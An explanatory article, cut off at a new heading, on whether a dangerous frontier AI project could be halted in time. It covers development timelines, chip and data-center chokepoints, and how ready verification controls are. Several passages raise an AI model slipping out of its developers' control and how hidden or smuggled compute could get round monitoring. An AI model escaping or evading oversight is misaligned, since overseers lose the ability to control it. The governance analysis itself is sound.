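# Can a fast-moving AI project be stopped in time? The checkpoints in AI development and their limits

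## What is the argument that there would be time to stop?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable in existence at the time. A small number of companies build such models, and the work takes specialized chips, very large data centers, huge quantities of data, a great deal of money and months of skilled labor. Some researchers fear that a future model could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by slipping out of its developers' control. Others reply that so large and slow an undertaking would give society several chances to step in. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

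1. Building a frontier AI system takes years, if one counts the chips and data centers as well as the training.
2. The work needs scarce inputs that outsiders can see.
3. Each input and each stage of the work is a checkpoint: a point at which someone inside or outside the project could halt it.
4. Therefore someone can halt a dangerous project before it does harm.

Prominent writers on the subject accept some of these steps and reject others. Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if someone recognizes the danger while a useful checkpoint still lies ahead and is willing and able to act fast enough.

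### How companies make a frontier model

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, until it performs well. This takes enormous computing power, or compute, which engineers measure in operations (FLOP) or in chips. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, so the effect of a halt depends on how far the work has progressed.

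| Stage | What happens | What a halt at this stage leaves in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | A few factories make the processors, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs) | Every chip already sold |
| Data center | A company installs the chips in large buildings with heavy power supply and cooling | The chips, which another builder could use |
| Data | Staff collect and filter text, code and images, and prepare practice tasks | The collected data |
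| Pre-training | The model learns to predict large amounts of data, usually over the longest stretch of training | Copies of a half-trained model |
| Post-training | Further training turns the model into a useful assistant or an agent that carries out tasks | A pre-trained model that someone else could finish |
| Testing | Staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, measure the model's abilities and look for dangerous ones | A finished model in storage |
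| Internal use | Employees put the model to work, often on AI research | A finished model, and whatever it has helped them discover |
| Release | Customers reach the model over the internet, or the company publishes the weights | Every copy that people have downloaded, if the company published the weights |

These stages overlap. Companies test a model during training as well as after it, and employees may use one version while colleagues train the next.

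The end of training changes the problem for anyone who wants to stop a model. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, while a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it afterwards. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Engineers call the running of a trained model inference. Before training ends, a government that wants to prevent inference has only to find and shut a huge facility. Afterwards it may have to find every small cluster that holds a copy. Copies exist even before the model is complete, because engineers save the weights at intervals throughout training. (They call these files "checkpoints" too, in a different sense from premise 3; "saved copies" avoids the confusion.)

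### Response time and time left

A stop prevents harm only if it comes soon enough. Response time is the time people need to notice a danger, decide to stop, and carry the stop out. Time left is the time between the first usable warning and the moment after which a stop no longer prevents the harm. If *n*, *d* and *c* stand for noticing, deciding and carrying out, and *T* for the time left, a stop works only if

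*n* + *d* + *c* < *T*.

In an invented case, a test on March 1 gives the first sign that a model still in training could help design a dangerous virus. Staff need 10 days to believe the result, managers and officials spend another 30 arguing about what to do, and engineers take one day to end the run and lock away the saved copies, so the response takes 41 days. If the company had planned to publish the weights on May 1, 61 days after the test, the stop works with 20 days to spare. If a thief copies the weights on April 1, 31 days after the test, the stop comes 10 days too late, even though everyone responded just as fast.

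The condition doesn't depend on the project's total length. A five-year project can still leave only a week between the first warning and the last moment when stopping would still work. Premise 1 therefore helps only if the warning comes early, because people who wait for evidence before acting can't use checkpoints that have already passed.

People could also act before any specific warning. Barnett leans this way because he thinks nobody can currently tell in advance where the points of no return are. For now, he recommends that governments take steps short of a halt: tracking chips, developing ways to monitor them, and requiring companies to report on their models' abilities, so that a later halt remains possible. Measures like these shorten response time, and earlier reporting also provides the first usable warning sooner.

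How late a project can be stopped depends on the kind of harm. If a product does damage gradually as millions of people adopt it, its maker can still withdraw it after release. Barnett puts the deadline much earlier for the most dangerous models. Once such a model exists and rivals know about it, its owner may be unable to prove to them that every copy is gone, and he calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. On that view, the last good checkpoint comes before training ends, and the later stages in the table matter much less.

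### Stopping one project, stopping all of them, and slowing down

A company can end its own project, and a government with the necessary powers can end one inside its borders, but neither step prevents the harm if somebody else soon builds the same thing. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that adversaries, especially states, can match the most advanced AI within months.

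Stopping every project takes an agreement between states. The campaign group PauseAI defines a pause as an international ban on creating superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Building the Pause Button*, the group says it does not expect any single country to pause, because that country would suffer the economic and strategic disadvantages while the whole world shared the benefit. Barnett sketches a possible agreement. States would prohibit training that uses more than an agreed amount of compute. They would gather all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, restrict research that makes the compute limit easier to get around, and verify one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous.

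*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends delaying superintelligence rather than stopping it. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, which is not a forecast, action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers believe that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow its arrival until the world is ready.

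Semafor described the plan as a temporary pause in frontier research. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, described it as a verified deal to ban runaway "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. These descriptions are compatible, since banning one kind of research can slow the whole field.

A slowdown might win political support more easily than a halt, but it would not be much easier to enforce. Barnett argues that governments need largely the same infrastructure to slow or steer AI development as to halt it, because in each case they have to know who is training what. A successful slowdown gives people more time to respond before dangerous systems exist, but it does not help them respond faster.

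### The case from scarce inputs

PauseAI comes closest to defending premises 2 and 3. Its main example is an old model, OpenAI's GPT-4, which the group says was trained on 25,000 Nvidia chips costing $10,000 each. That is $250 million for chips, excluding buildings and power. PauseAI concludes from such numbers that training runs are "hard to hide, at least in the near future". It adds that single companies dominate some steps in chipmaking, which gives governments a few places to apply pressure.

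PauseAI also says that governments are not yet equipped to use these checkpoints, writing that "As of now we do not have a Pause Button". To build one, governments would have to find out where the chips are, require chip designers to install software that blocks heavy use without a license, and create a body to issue the licenses. PauseAI's claim that the checkpoints exist therefore depends on governments preparing to use them.

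Barnett agrees that, for now, a handful of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers. He worries that this will not last, as chips spread and algorithmic progress (better methods that reach the same capability with less compute) makes dangerous training possible on smaller clusters. He says only that the window "may be closing".

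Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI has a real bottleneck. They write that the control of nuclear weapons was somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and that AI has no physical equivalent. They regard US export controls on chips as a modest measure that does little to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, since publicly available models trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most.

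This conflicts with PauseAI's position less than it seems to, because Kapoor and Narayanan are asking whether anyone can keep an existing capability out of the wrong hands, while PauseAI and Barnett want to prevent the first dangerous model from being built. If every large training run stopped, there would be no new frontier model for others to match. The objection is still a strong argument against halting one company's project while the rest continue.

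### The case from gradual change

Writers who think that technology changes the world slowly lend support to Premise 1. The best-known version of their case is Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. It divides the path from a new idea to its effects on society into four stages, each with its own "speed limits": inventing a method, building products from it, early adoption by users, and the adaptation of organizations and laws.

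Self-driving cars show what limits the speed of product development. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but a car has to learn on real roads, where mistakes are dangerous. Developers could only expand each round of testing a little beyond the one before, so the process took more than two decades. On adoption, Narayanan cited a survey in slides for a World Bank conference. It found that about 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. The slides compare the last stage to the electrification of factories, which required changes in how firms worked.

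The two argue that society will seldom need to halt AI development, not that somebody could halt a dangerous project. Their 2025 guide to their thesis, on the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes "many points of leverage". They place these mostly at deployment, when people put AI to use, and conclude that the speed of development matters less than others think. In the 2026 essay, they write that slow adoption supports their view of jobs but does not rule out misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adopt anything. They rely on stronger defenses across society to counter misuse.

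Narayanan accepts that a pause could be justified in some cases. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a debate with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, he called pausing AI development one of the least effective ways to reduce the risk of AI-assisted bioterrorism. Cotra then asked what he would think if a trial showed that AI could already talk high school students through making smallpox. He replied that he could see "some version of a pause being warranted" if the evidence were compelling and no freely available model were as good.

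*The Boring Truth About AI* (2024), by Columbia University professor Amar Bhidé, supports the argument for halting even less. Bhidé likens AI to telephony and vaccines and denies that it resembles the atomic bomb. He notes that IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion 40 years after an IBM researcher wrote a first chess program, and that IBM's later Watson system failed commercially. His examples end with the chatbots of 2022 and 2023, so they are weak evidence about the pace since then. His more relevant claim is that technological development is a game with so many players that it "defies top-down command and control". If that is true of AI, no one is in a position to stop it even if change is slow, and premise 3 fails.

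*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, disputes the idea of speed limits. It argues that the boldest adopters set the pace, and that the adopters who matter most are governments, armed forces and AI companies. Little prevents an AI company from using its newest model at once. If that model speeds up the design of its successor, the dangerous part of the process can take place before hospitals or factories have adopted anything. The group points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the two decades spent on self-driving cars reflect how much data current AI needs in order to learn. It sees no reason why that need should stay fixed. The group expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement between 2027 and 2035, with growth that is continuous but very steep.

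Cotra argues that AI may take decades to reach the last cautious profession, but the first catastrophic use could come much sooner because the people behind it would ignore the rules and habits that slow everyone else. She sees a good chance that the transition happens inside AI companies over a few years, too fast for "a robust policy response". If she is right, slow adoption adds no time to stop, because the harm doesn't depend on adoption. Slow adoption would add a good deal of time if the harm required millions of people to hand work over to AI.

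Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-improvement will not produce superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie largely outside the software. They and the AI Futures authors explained their disagreement in a joint statement published by Asterisk in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The statement defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, faster and at lower cost. Narayanan and Kapoor think building it would require a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace. The AI Futures authors expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI systems fully automate AI research. Both groups agree that rapid gains made in secret would be dangerous, and that independent auditors should examine frontier systems during training as well as at the end.

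They have also named evidence that could change their minds. Narayanan told Cotra that a real-world skill developed purely or mostly in a laboratory would count heavily against the speed limits, as would company records of AI systems taking over broad decisions. In a footnote to the 2025 guide, he and Kapoor write that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems achieve self-improvement.

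## How long does it take to build a frontier AI system?

A company with no chips of its own would need roughly two years to produce a frontier model. A company that already has a large data center and a pre-trained model can probably release an improved one in two or three months. Both figures are estimates, because AI companies announce when they release a model but seldom say when they began it. Outsiders know much more about data center construction, which is visible in permits and satellite images, than about training.

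### Chips and data centers

The longest job in the chain is building a chip factory, or fab. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, which uses figures from 2025, estimates that a new cutting-edge fab takes four to five years to build. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the computing power, cost and abilities of AI systems.) Upgrading an existing fab takes about two years, partly because the main machines arrive 12 to 18 months after they are ordered. These delays limit how fast the world's stock of AI chips can grow, but they don't hold up the next model, which will run on chips from existing factories.

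Epoch AI estimates that a company ordering tens of thousands of chips waits about half a year for them. It bases this on older cases, such as the six months Meta needed to add 10,000 Nvidia chips to a cluster, so the wait in 2026 may be different. New designs also come into wide use later than their launch dates suggest. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Nesov expects buyers to install most units of an Nvidia system announced for 2027 only in 2029.

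Data centers vary most in how long they take to build. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that builders in most US markets take 18 to 24 months to put up the shell, and that the average wait for electricity is four years. The biggest AI sites have often gone faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power, enough for about a million US homes, though some of those dates were still projections. Both sets of figures can be right, because Epoch AI counts from when builders clear the land, and a company may have applied for power long before that.

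The fastest build on record is Colossus, the first large data center of Elon Musk's company xAI, which took 122 days. For its second site, Colossus 2, xAI projected 12 months to a gigawatt. According to Epoch AI's later data, the site had no working capacity in early September 2025 and 280,000 H100-equivalents six weeks later. (One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100 chip.) In April 2026, just over 13 months after Epoch AI's first entry for the site, it had 560,000, or 40% of the capacity Epoch AI had forecast for 2026. Meta's Hyperion site is slower. It first appears in the data in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects no working chips there until January 2028.

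Even if a large data center is built quickly, a government watching by satellite would typically learn of it months before any training could begin there. Large sites need huge cooling units, which are hard to hide. When Epoch AI sees a finished roof, it assumes another 150 days for fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network before the building starts operating.

In September 2024 the largest AI data center had the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips. By late May 2026 Meta's Prometheus site had reached the equivalent of 760,000, and Epoch AI calculates that the record has doubled every seven months. The record for electrical power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because newer chips do more work per watt. In November 2026 Epoch AI described Colossus 2 as the largest AI data center in the world. A gigawatt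 of servers costs about $44 billion, and Epoch AI expected one Microsoft site to cost more than $100 billion when complete.

Epoch AI also predicted that this growth would slow, because each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning the compute and using it. The evidence so far is mixed. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 2.5 times a year from 2024 to 2026, which is slower than in 2023 but still fast. If the prediction comes true, premise 1 (that building a frontier system takes years) will be stronger for companies that want much more compute than they have, but the slowdown won't affect what they can do with the data centers they already own.

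### Pre-training

GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, according to *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). In a comment on the LessWrong post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, an Epoch AI researcher wrote that large runs, such as the one for Meta's Llama 3, often take up to 90 days. Epoch AI estimates from 38 models that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

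Companies have a reason not to let runs grow indefinitely. A longer run uses more compute, but it ties the company to the methods and chips it had at the start. Suppose a company wants the best model it can have on a fixed date, and chips and methods together improve at a steady rate *g*. A run of length *L* must start *L* before that date, with chips and methods that are worse by a factor of e^(−*gL*). The value of the run is then proportional to

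*L* × e^(−*gL*),

which is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that better methods are worth a factor of 3 a year and better chips a factor of 1.35. That gives *g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, and a best length of 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This simple version of the calculation reproduces Epoch AI's own central estimate. If methods improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length would fall to 5.7 months, so faster research (by people or by AI systems) would tend to shorten the period in which anyone could halt a run.

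Epoch AI's trend in training times reaches the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with a wide margin of error, and implies runs of about seven months in late 2026. The pseudonymous LessWrong commenter gw (2026) writes in *gw's Shortform* that outsiders usually estimate three to four months for the largest runs. Neither figure comes from a company's records of a 2026 run, and Epoch AI's trend is based on models with known training times, many of which are old models. The public evidence therefore doesn't support an estimate much more precise than three to seven months.

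These durations are for the largest runs, but a run of fixed size takes less time as data centers get bigger. Lee calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could already do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month, or about one every 31 hours, if it did nothing else. If a dangerous model needed only as much compute as GPT-4, perhaps because of better methods, a company with such a site could train it over a weekend.

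### From a pre-trained model to a release

Public evidence on post-training and safety testing is thin. Two clues from OpenAI give a rough idea of the time involved.

The first concerns a model codenamed Spud. The news aggregator gentic.news reports that OpenAI finished pre-training it and that it was probably GPT-5.5. The commenter gw dates Spud to about March 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23. If pre-training ended in March, the remaining work before release took three to eight weeks.

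The second clue suggests a longer gap. gw guesses from the labels on an OpenAI chart that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model that shared its pre-training, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) dates OpenAI's publication of that solution to September 8. Customers had GPT-6.2 Astra by November 17, when the programmer Willison (2026) wrote about it. If gw is right, OpenAI was using the model, or a close relative, for advanced research at least ten weeks before the release, and stopping the model at release would not have prevented that research.

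In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public, because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. It gave some companies access so that they could scan critical software for flaws. Nine weeks later, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards. A company can therefore delay a release when it sees a reason to, but this delay lasted about two months, and some companies were using the restricted model throughout.

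These last stages can change a model a great deal, even though they are short. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earns a good score. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a pre-trained model predicts text it has not seen. GPT-4o scored 127 on a general index of capability and o3 scored 149, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to RL. The two models were released 11 months apart, according to Epoch AI.

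Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reads the same data as showing little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. On that reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training. Similar losses don't prove that OpenAI reused one pre-trained model, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of the measurement. Still, a rule that blocked only improvements in pre-training after GPT-4 would apparently not have prevented most of the progress that followed.

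Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, puts more weight on pre-training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that the other methods mostly harness intelligence that pre-training has already produced, and he proposes that companies agree on limits based partly on loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), his counterpart at Anthropic, welcomes the proposal but points out that the measure does not cover RL. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic worries that companies under such a limit would push RL harder and use the time to find better training methods. Both men could be right, since a stronger pre-trained model gives post-training more to work with, and a company that already has a strong one can keep improving it for a long time.

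### How often new models come out

Release dates are the most reliable evidence of how long the whole process takes. The table uses Epoch AI's list of models up to early August 2026. Later dates come from OpenAI's website, Riley's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), and *AI Watch* (2026) by The CODEW, a small technology blog. The table leaves out most of the cheaper versions that companies release between their main models.

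| Series | Releases in 2026 | Average gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI GPT | 5.3 Codex (Feb 5), 5.4 (Mar 5), 5.5 (Apr 23), 5.6 (Jul 9), 6 Astra (Sep 3), 6.2 Astra (by Nov 17) | 8 weeks |
| Anthropic Claude Opus | 4.6 (Feb 5), 4.7 (Apr 16), 4.8 (May 28), 5 (Jul 24), 5.5 (Sep 22) | 8 weeks |
| Anthropic Claude Fable | 5 (Jun 9), 5.1 (early Sep), 5.2 (Nov 9) | 11 weeks |
| Google Gemini Flash | 3.5 (May 19), 3.6 (Jul 21), 3.8 (early Sep) | 8 weeks |

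Flash is Google's faster and cheaper line, so its release dates are weaker evidence of how quickly the frontier advances. Google released the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro on February 19, three months after Gemini 3 Pro, and had Gemini 4 by October.

A company can release models eight weeks apart without building each one from scratch in that time, because some releases improve an existing pre-trained model and the company can work on several models at once. The commenter gw guesses that five to six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, and OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra in that period. The chart that OpenAI published on November 22, days after GPT-6.2 came out, included an internal model with a better pre-training score. Stopping GPT-6.2 on its release day would therefore have left a potential successor in storage.

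AI may also progress more during each gap than it used to. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The commenter gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the acceleration may be temporary. While it lasts, a regulator who takes two months to assess a model has more progress to catch up on afterward.

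### Why adding up the stages misleads

Done one after another, the steps would take between seven and nine years: four to five years for a fab, two to three for a very large data center, half a year for chips, three to four months for pre-training, and one to three months for the rest. No company has to wait that long, because the fabs already exist, chips arrive while builders are finishing the data center, and staff gather data in the meantime.

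The next table shows two illustrative timelines, one for a newcomer and one for an established company. The newcomer has money and skilled staff but no hardware, and buys chips from existing fabs. The established company has a working data center and a pre-trained model. Eighteen months for construction is the middle of Epoch AI's one-to-two-year range for an ordinary large site. Four months for pre-training is the upper end of the outside estimates that gw cites, and two months for the final stages is a guess based on the clues above.

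| Work | Newcomer | Established company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building the data center | Months 0–18 | Already running |
| Waiting for chips | Months 12–18 | Already installed |
| Collecting data | Months 0–18 | Mostly in hand |
| Pre-training | Months 18–22 | Already done |
| Post-training and testing | Months 22–24 | Months 0–2 |
| Release | End of month 24 | End of month 2 |

If the established company had to pre-train a new model first, the whole process would take about six months, or nine months if the training run lasted seven months. A newcomer that spent 3.6 years reaching a gigawatt of power capacity and then trained for seven months would need more than four years.

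A newcomer can also be much quicker than the table suggests. xAI is close to an example, although it already had a research team and an earlier model when it built Colossus to train Grok 3. The site took 122 days to build and had 100,000 chips running by September 2, 2024. Epoch AI dates Grok 3 to April 9, 2025, so the whole effort took about 11 months. Grok 3 scored 139 on Epoch AI's capability index, when the best model scored about 145 and the top score was rising by 14 points a year. That puts Grok 3 roughly five months behind the frontier.

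A newcomer may not have to build a data center. Cloud companies rent out hundreds or a few thousand chips at a few days' notice, and Epoch AI estimates that this is enough for a training run about the size of the one behind DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model from December 2024. Developers can sometimes rent even the largest sites. Epoch AI now lists Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, as the user of Colossus 1. Such a tenant skips the 18 months of construction, the stage that outsiders can see most easily.

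On the other hand, newcomers have to catch up with leaders who keep expanding. If the capacity of the largest data center keeps doubling every seven months, a site designed to match the record when construction starts will have about a sixth of the record capacity 18 months later. That gap may keep a newcomer from taking the lead. It offers less protection if AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, because a newcomer could reach that level after the leaders and still do harm.

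The timelines also leave out the experiments that come before a final training run. Followers can copy much of what the leaders have learned, so in theory they should need fewer experiments. Epoch AI looked for this effect in the spending of two Chinese companies and found it at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, so the evidence is inconclusive.

The established company's timeline is more worrying for anyone who wants to stop a project. In the hypothetical case of the dangerous virus, the response took 41 days. The company releases its model 60 days after post-training starts, so a response that long succeeds only if the first warning comes within the first 19 days. The newcomer takes 24 months, which leaves far more time, but it has no model to test for most of that period. A warning in month 10 would have to come from elsewhere, such as a rival's model that had already shown the dangerous ability.

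### Is data a checkpoint?

Pre-training needs a huge collection of text, code and images, but a government trying to stop a project would find this data harder to withhold than chips. Unlike chips, data can be copied for any number of companies to use at once, and training doesn't use it up. A company that has trained one frontier model still has the data for the next. Unless it was made to delete that data, a ban on further collection would mainly stop it from adding specialist material and information about recent events.

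A newcomer has more to do. It can download archives of the public web, but it has to license or buy other material, and its staff must remove duplicates, junk and anything they don't want the model to learn. A court order or refusals by publishers could slow that work, but would delay the model only if preparing the data took longer than building the data center. On the timeline above, the staff have 18 months to prepare the data.

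Post-training uses a different kind of data, much of which models now produce themselves. In RL, people (or other models) supply a task and a way to score the answers, and the model being trained generates the attempts. A programming problem with an automatic test can yield thousands of scored attempts without anyone writing an example. Generating these attempts mainly takes computing power for inference, so a company with plenty of chips can make more of this data whenever it likes, without relying on an outside supplier that could refuse.

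This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. When checking an answer requires a physical test, such as trying a laboratory procedure, data arrives no faster than people or robots can run experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about self-driving cars applies here, since the cars had to learn on real roads. Some institutions may also hold records that nobody else has, such as detailed results from work on dangerous viruses. Keeping these records private might prevent a model from learning one dangerous skill, or at least weaken that skill, but the company could still train the model without them.

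## Can control of chips and data centers stop a project?

Most proposals for halting AI start with hardware because chips can't be copied the way data can. A government that controls the supply of chips can stop a company that has none and slow one that has too few. Restrictions on new chips may have little effect for months or years on a company that already has a full data center. To stop that company sooner, a government has to inspect the data center or switch it off.

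The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons for focusing on compute: frontier models need a lot of it, outsiders can detect it, suppliers can withhold it, inspectors can measure it, and very few companies make the hardware. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

Outsiders can already estimate chip production. Epoch AI calculates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026. A large cluster would also be difficult to hide, even inside a mountain. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a bunker that runs on diesel generators. Ten thousand advanced chips would burn about one tank truck of fuel a day, and 200,000 chips about 20. By the same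 arithmetic, 1,000 chips would need a truck only every ten days, so dangerous training will stay hard to hide only if it continues to need many chips.

Much of the detailed work on these controls comes from MIRI, which favors a halt, or from people close to it. Barnett works at MIRI, as do Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book.

### The supply chain, link by link

The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints circuits on silicon with very short-wavelength light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines, which weigh 200 tons and cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. TSMC and a few other chipmakers use them. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which only a handful of suppliers make. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than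 a decade to reproduce this supply chain.

The table combines these facts with Epoch AI's lead times. Its last column gives a rough estimate of how long each measure would take to affect an AI developer after a government decided to use it.

| Link | What a government could do | When a developer would feel it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lithography machines | Block exports of new machines | After more than a year, since machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive and existing factories keep running |
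| Memory and silicon wafers | Stop deliveries to chipmakers | When chipmakers have used up their stocks |
| Chip factories | Close them or limit their output | Within about half a year, the usual wait for a large order |
| Finished chips | License each sale and keep a register of owners | At the next delivery |
| Data centers | Send inspectors, limit the connections between chips, or cut the power | At once |

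The links in the chip supply chain with the fewest companies are the furthest from the training run, so controls there take the longest to affect an AI developer. Closing a data center works immediately, but only the country that hosts it can easily do that.

Even a short delay in banning chip production could allow a large increase in computing power. Epoch AI puts the computing power of Broadcom's shipments in that quarter at 2 million H100-equivalents, while the largest data center in May 2026 had 760,000. If a ban came one quarter late, this product line alone could add about two and a half times the capacity of that data center.

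Barnett thinks governments could track new chips much more easily than chips that companies have already sold. Smuggled chips leave no formal records, armed forces may refuse to reveal what they keep at secret sites, and states that expect a ban may stockpile hardware. He recommends selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power instead, so that the chips stay in a few large data centers.

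### Which controls are ready?

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list 35 measures in six groups and grade the technology for each. In these grades, which they call preliminary, 15 measures are high, meaning that no technological hurdles remain. Another 12 are medium, meaning that real-world use would take significant effort. The other 8 are low, meaning that they lack even a working prototype and that important aspects are still undefined.

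| Group | High | Medium | Low | A measure with a high grade | A measure with a low grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip location | 3 | 1 | 1 | Regular inspections of data centers | Location tracking inside the chip |
| Chip manufacturing | 2 | 2 | 1 | Closing factories in a way that others can confirm | Checking that new chips contain the required controls |
| Compute monitoring | 2 | 3 | 3 | Setting a compute threshold | Enforcing rules through the chip itself |
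| Other monitoring | 4 | 2 | 1 | Protecting whistleblowers | Using AI systems as auditors |
| Limiting proliferation | 2 | 2 | 2 | Restricting the release of weights | Models that nobody can retrain for dangerous tasks |
| Research | 2 | 2 | 0 | Tracking key researchers | None |

The grades cover only technology, not law, politics or cost. For example, espionage and shutting down chip factories both get high grades.

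Most of the measures that are ready to use are blunt. Governments know how to count chips, inspect buildings and turn machines off. They don't yet have a trusted way to make sure that a data center still serving customers isn't also used for a forbidden training run. Without one, Barnett writes, states might have to power down or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. That would end the income from existing models, making a halt much more expensive and probably harder to agree on.

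Some partial methods exist. Barnett and colleagues rate highly controls on whole data centers, such as limits on the connections between chips, or outside measurements that help classify the work. The UN board suggests fitting existing hardware with tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the links between chips. These devices would show how much energy the chips use and how they communicate, but not what they are computing.

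Controls inside the chip could be more precise. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a proposal whose authors include a member of PauseAI, describes several. A cap would limit the number of operations. An offline license would let a chip work only while it held valid permission from a regulator. A fixed-set design would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a small group of other chips, so that a developer couldn't link thousands together. The proposal acknowledges that such hardware is not ready to use.

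Experts disagree about how long it would take to develop verification hardware that rival states could trust. The UN board's range runs from an optimistic view, that the hardware would reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, to a pessimistic view that it is impossible. The board expects sophisticated on-chip systems to take a few years to develop and install on enough of the world's hardware.

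Even if every new chip had working controls, the old chips would remain. If the computing power of the chips sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for 2024 to 2026, the total computing power of all chips will eventually grow at the same rate. Chips more than *t* years old would then make up 1/2.5^*t* of the total, so chips without controls would fall to 40% after one year and 16% after two. But that 16% would be all the AI chips that exist today, apart from any that had worn out, and a developer could still train a model on them.

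### What would a halt to chip production achieve?

Barnett and colleagues also propose a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. It would be easier to verify than most agreements, because chip factories are large, expensive and fragile, and only dozens of them matter. Rival states could confirm from satellite images and electricity use that a factory had shut. Nobody would have to inspect computer code or decide which training runs were safe. Barnett and colleagues think one state could even impose the moratorium alone as a last resort.

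A moratorium wouldn't stop a project that already has its chips. The proposal depends on the possibility that the hardware for dangerous AI does not exist yet. It projected that AI computing power would grow tenfold over the following two years and a hundredfold by 2030. More than a year of that growth has now happened, so the premise is weaker than it was in July 2025.

They write that controls on existing chips and on research would help but "may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades". That seems optimistic. If better methods reduced the compute needed for a given capability threefold every year, the amount needed would fall by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000, in a decade. Existing chips could then be enough for a capability that is far beyond them today. For the delay to last decades, algorithmic progress would have to slow sharply, either because governments restricted research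 or because progress depends on a growing supply of chips.

A moratorium on chip production would also conflict with on-chip controls, which spread as owners buy new chips. If production stopped before the controls were ready, existing chips would lack them, and governments would have to rely on inspections and devices added to existing data centers.

### Compute thresholds and what erodes them

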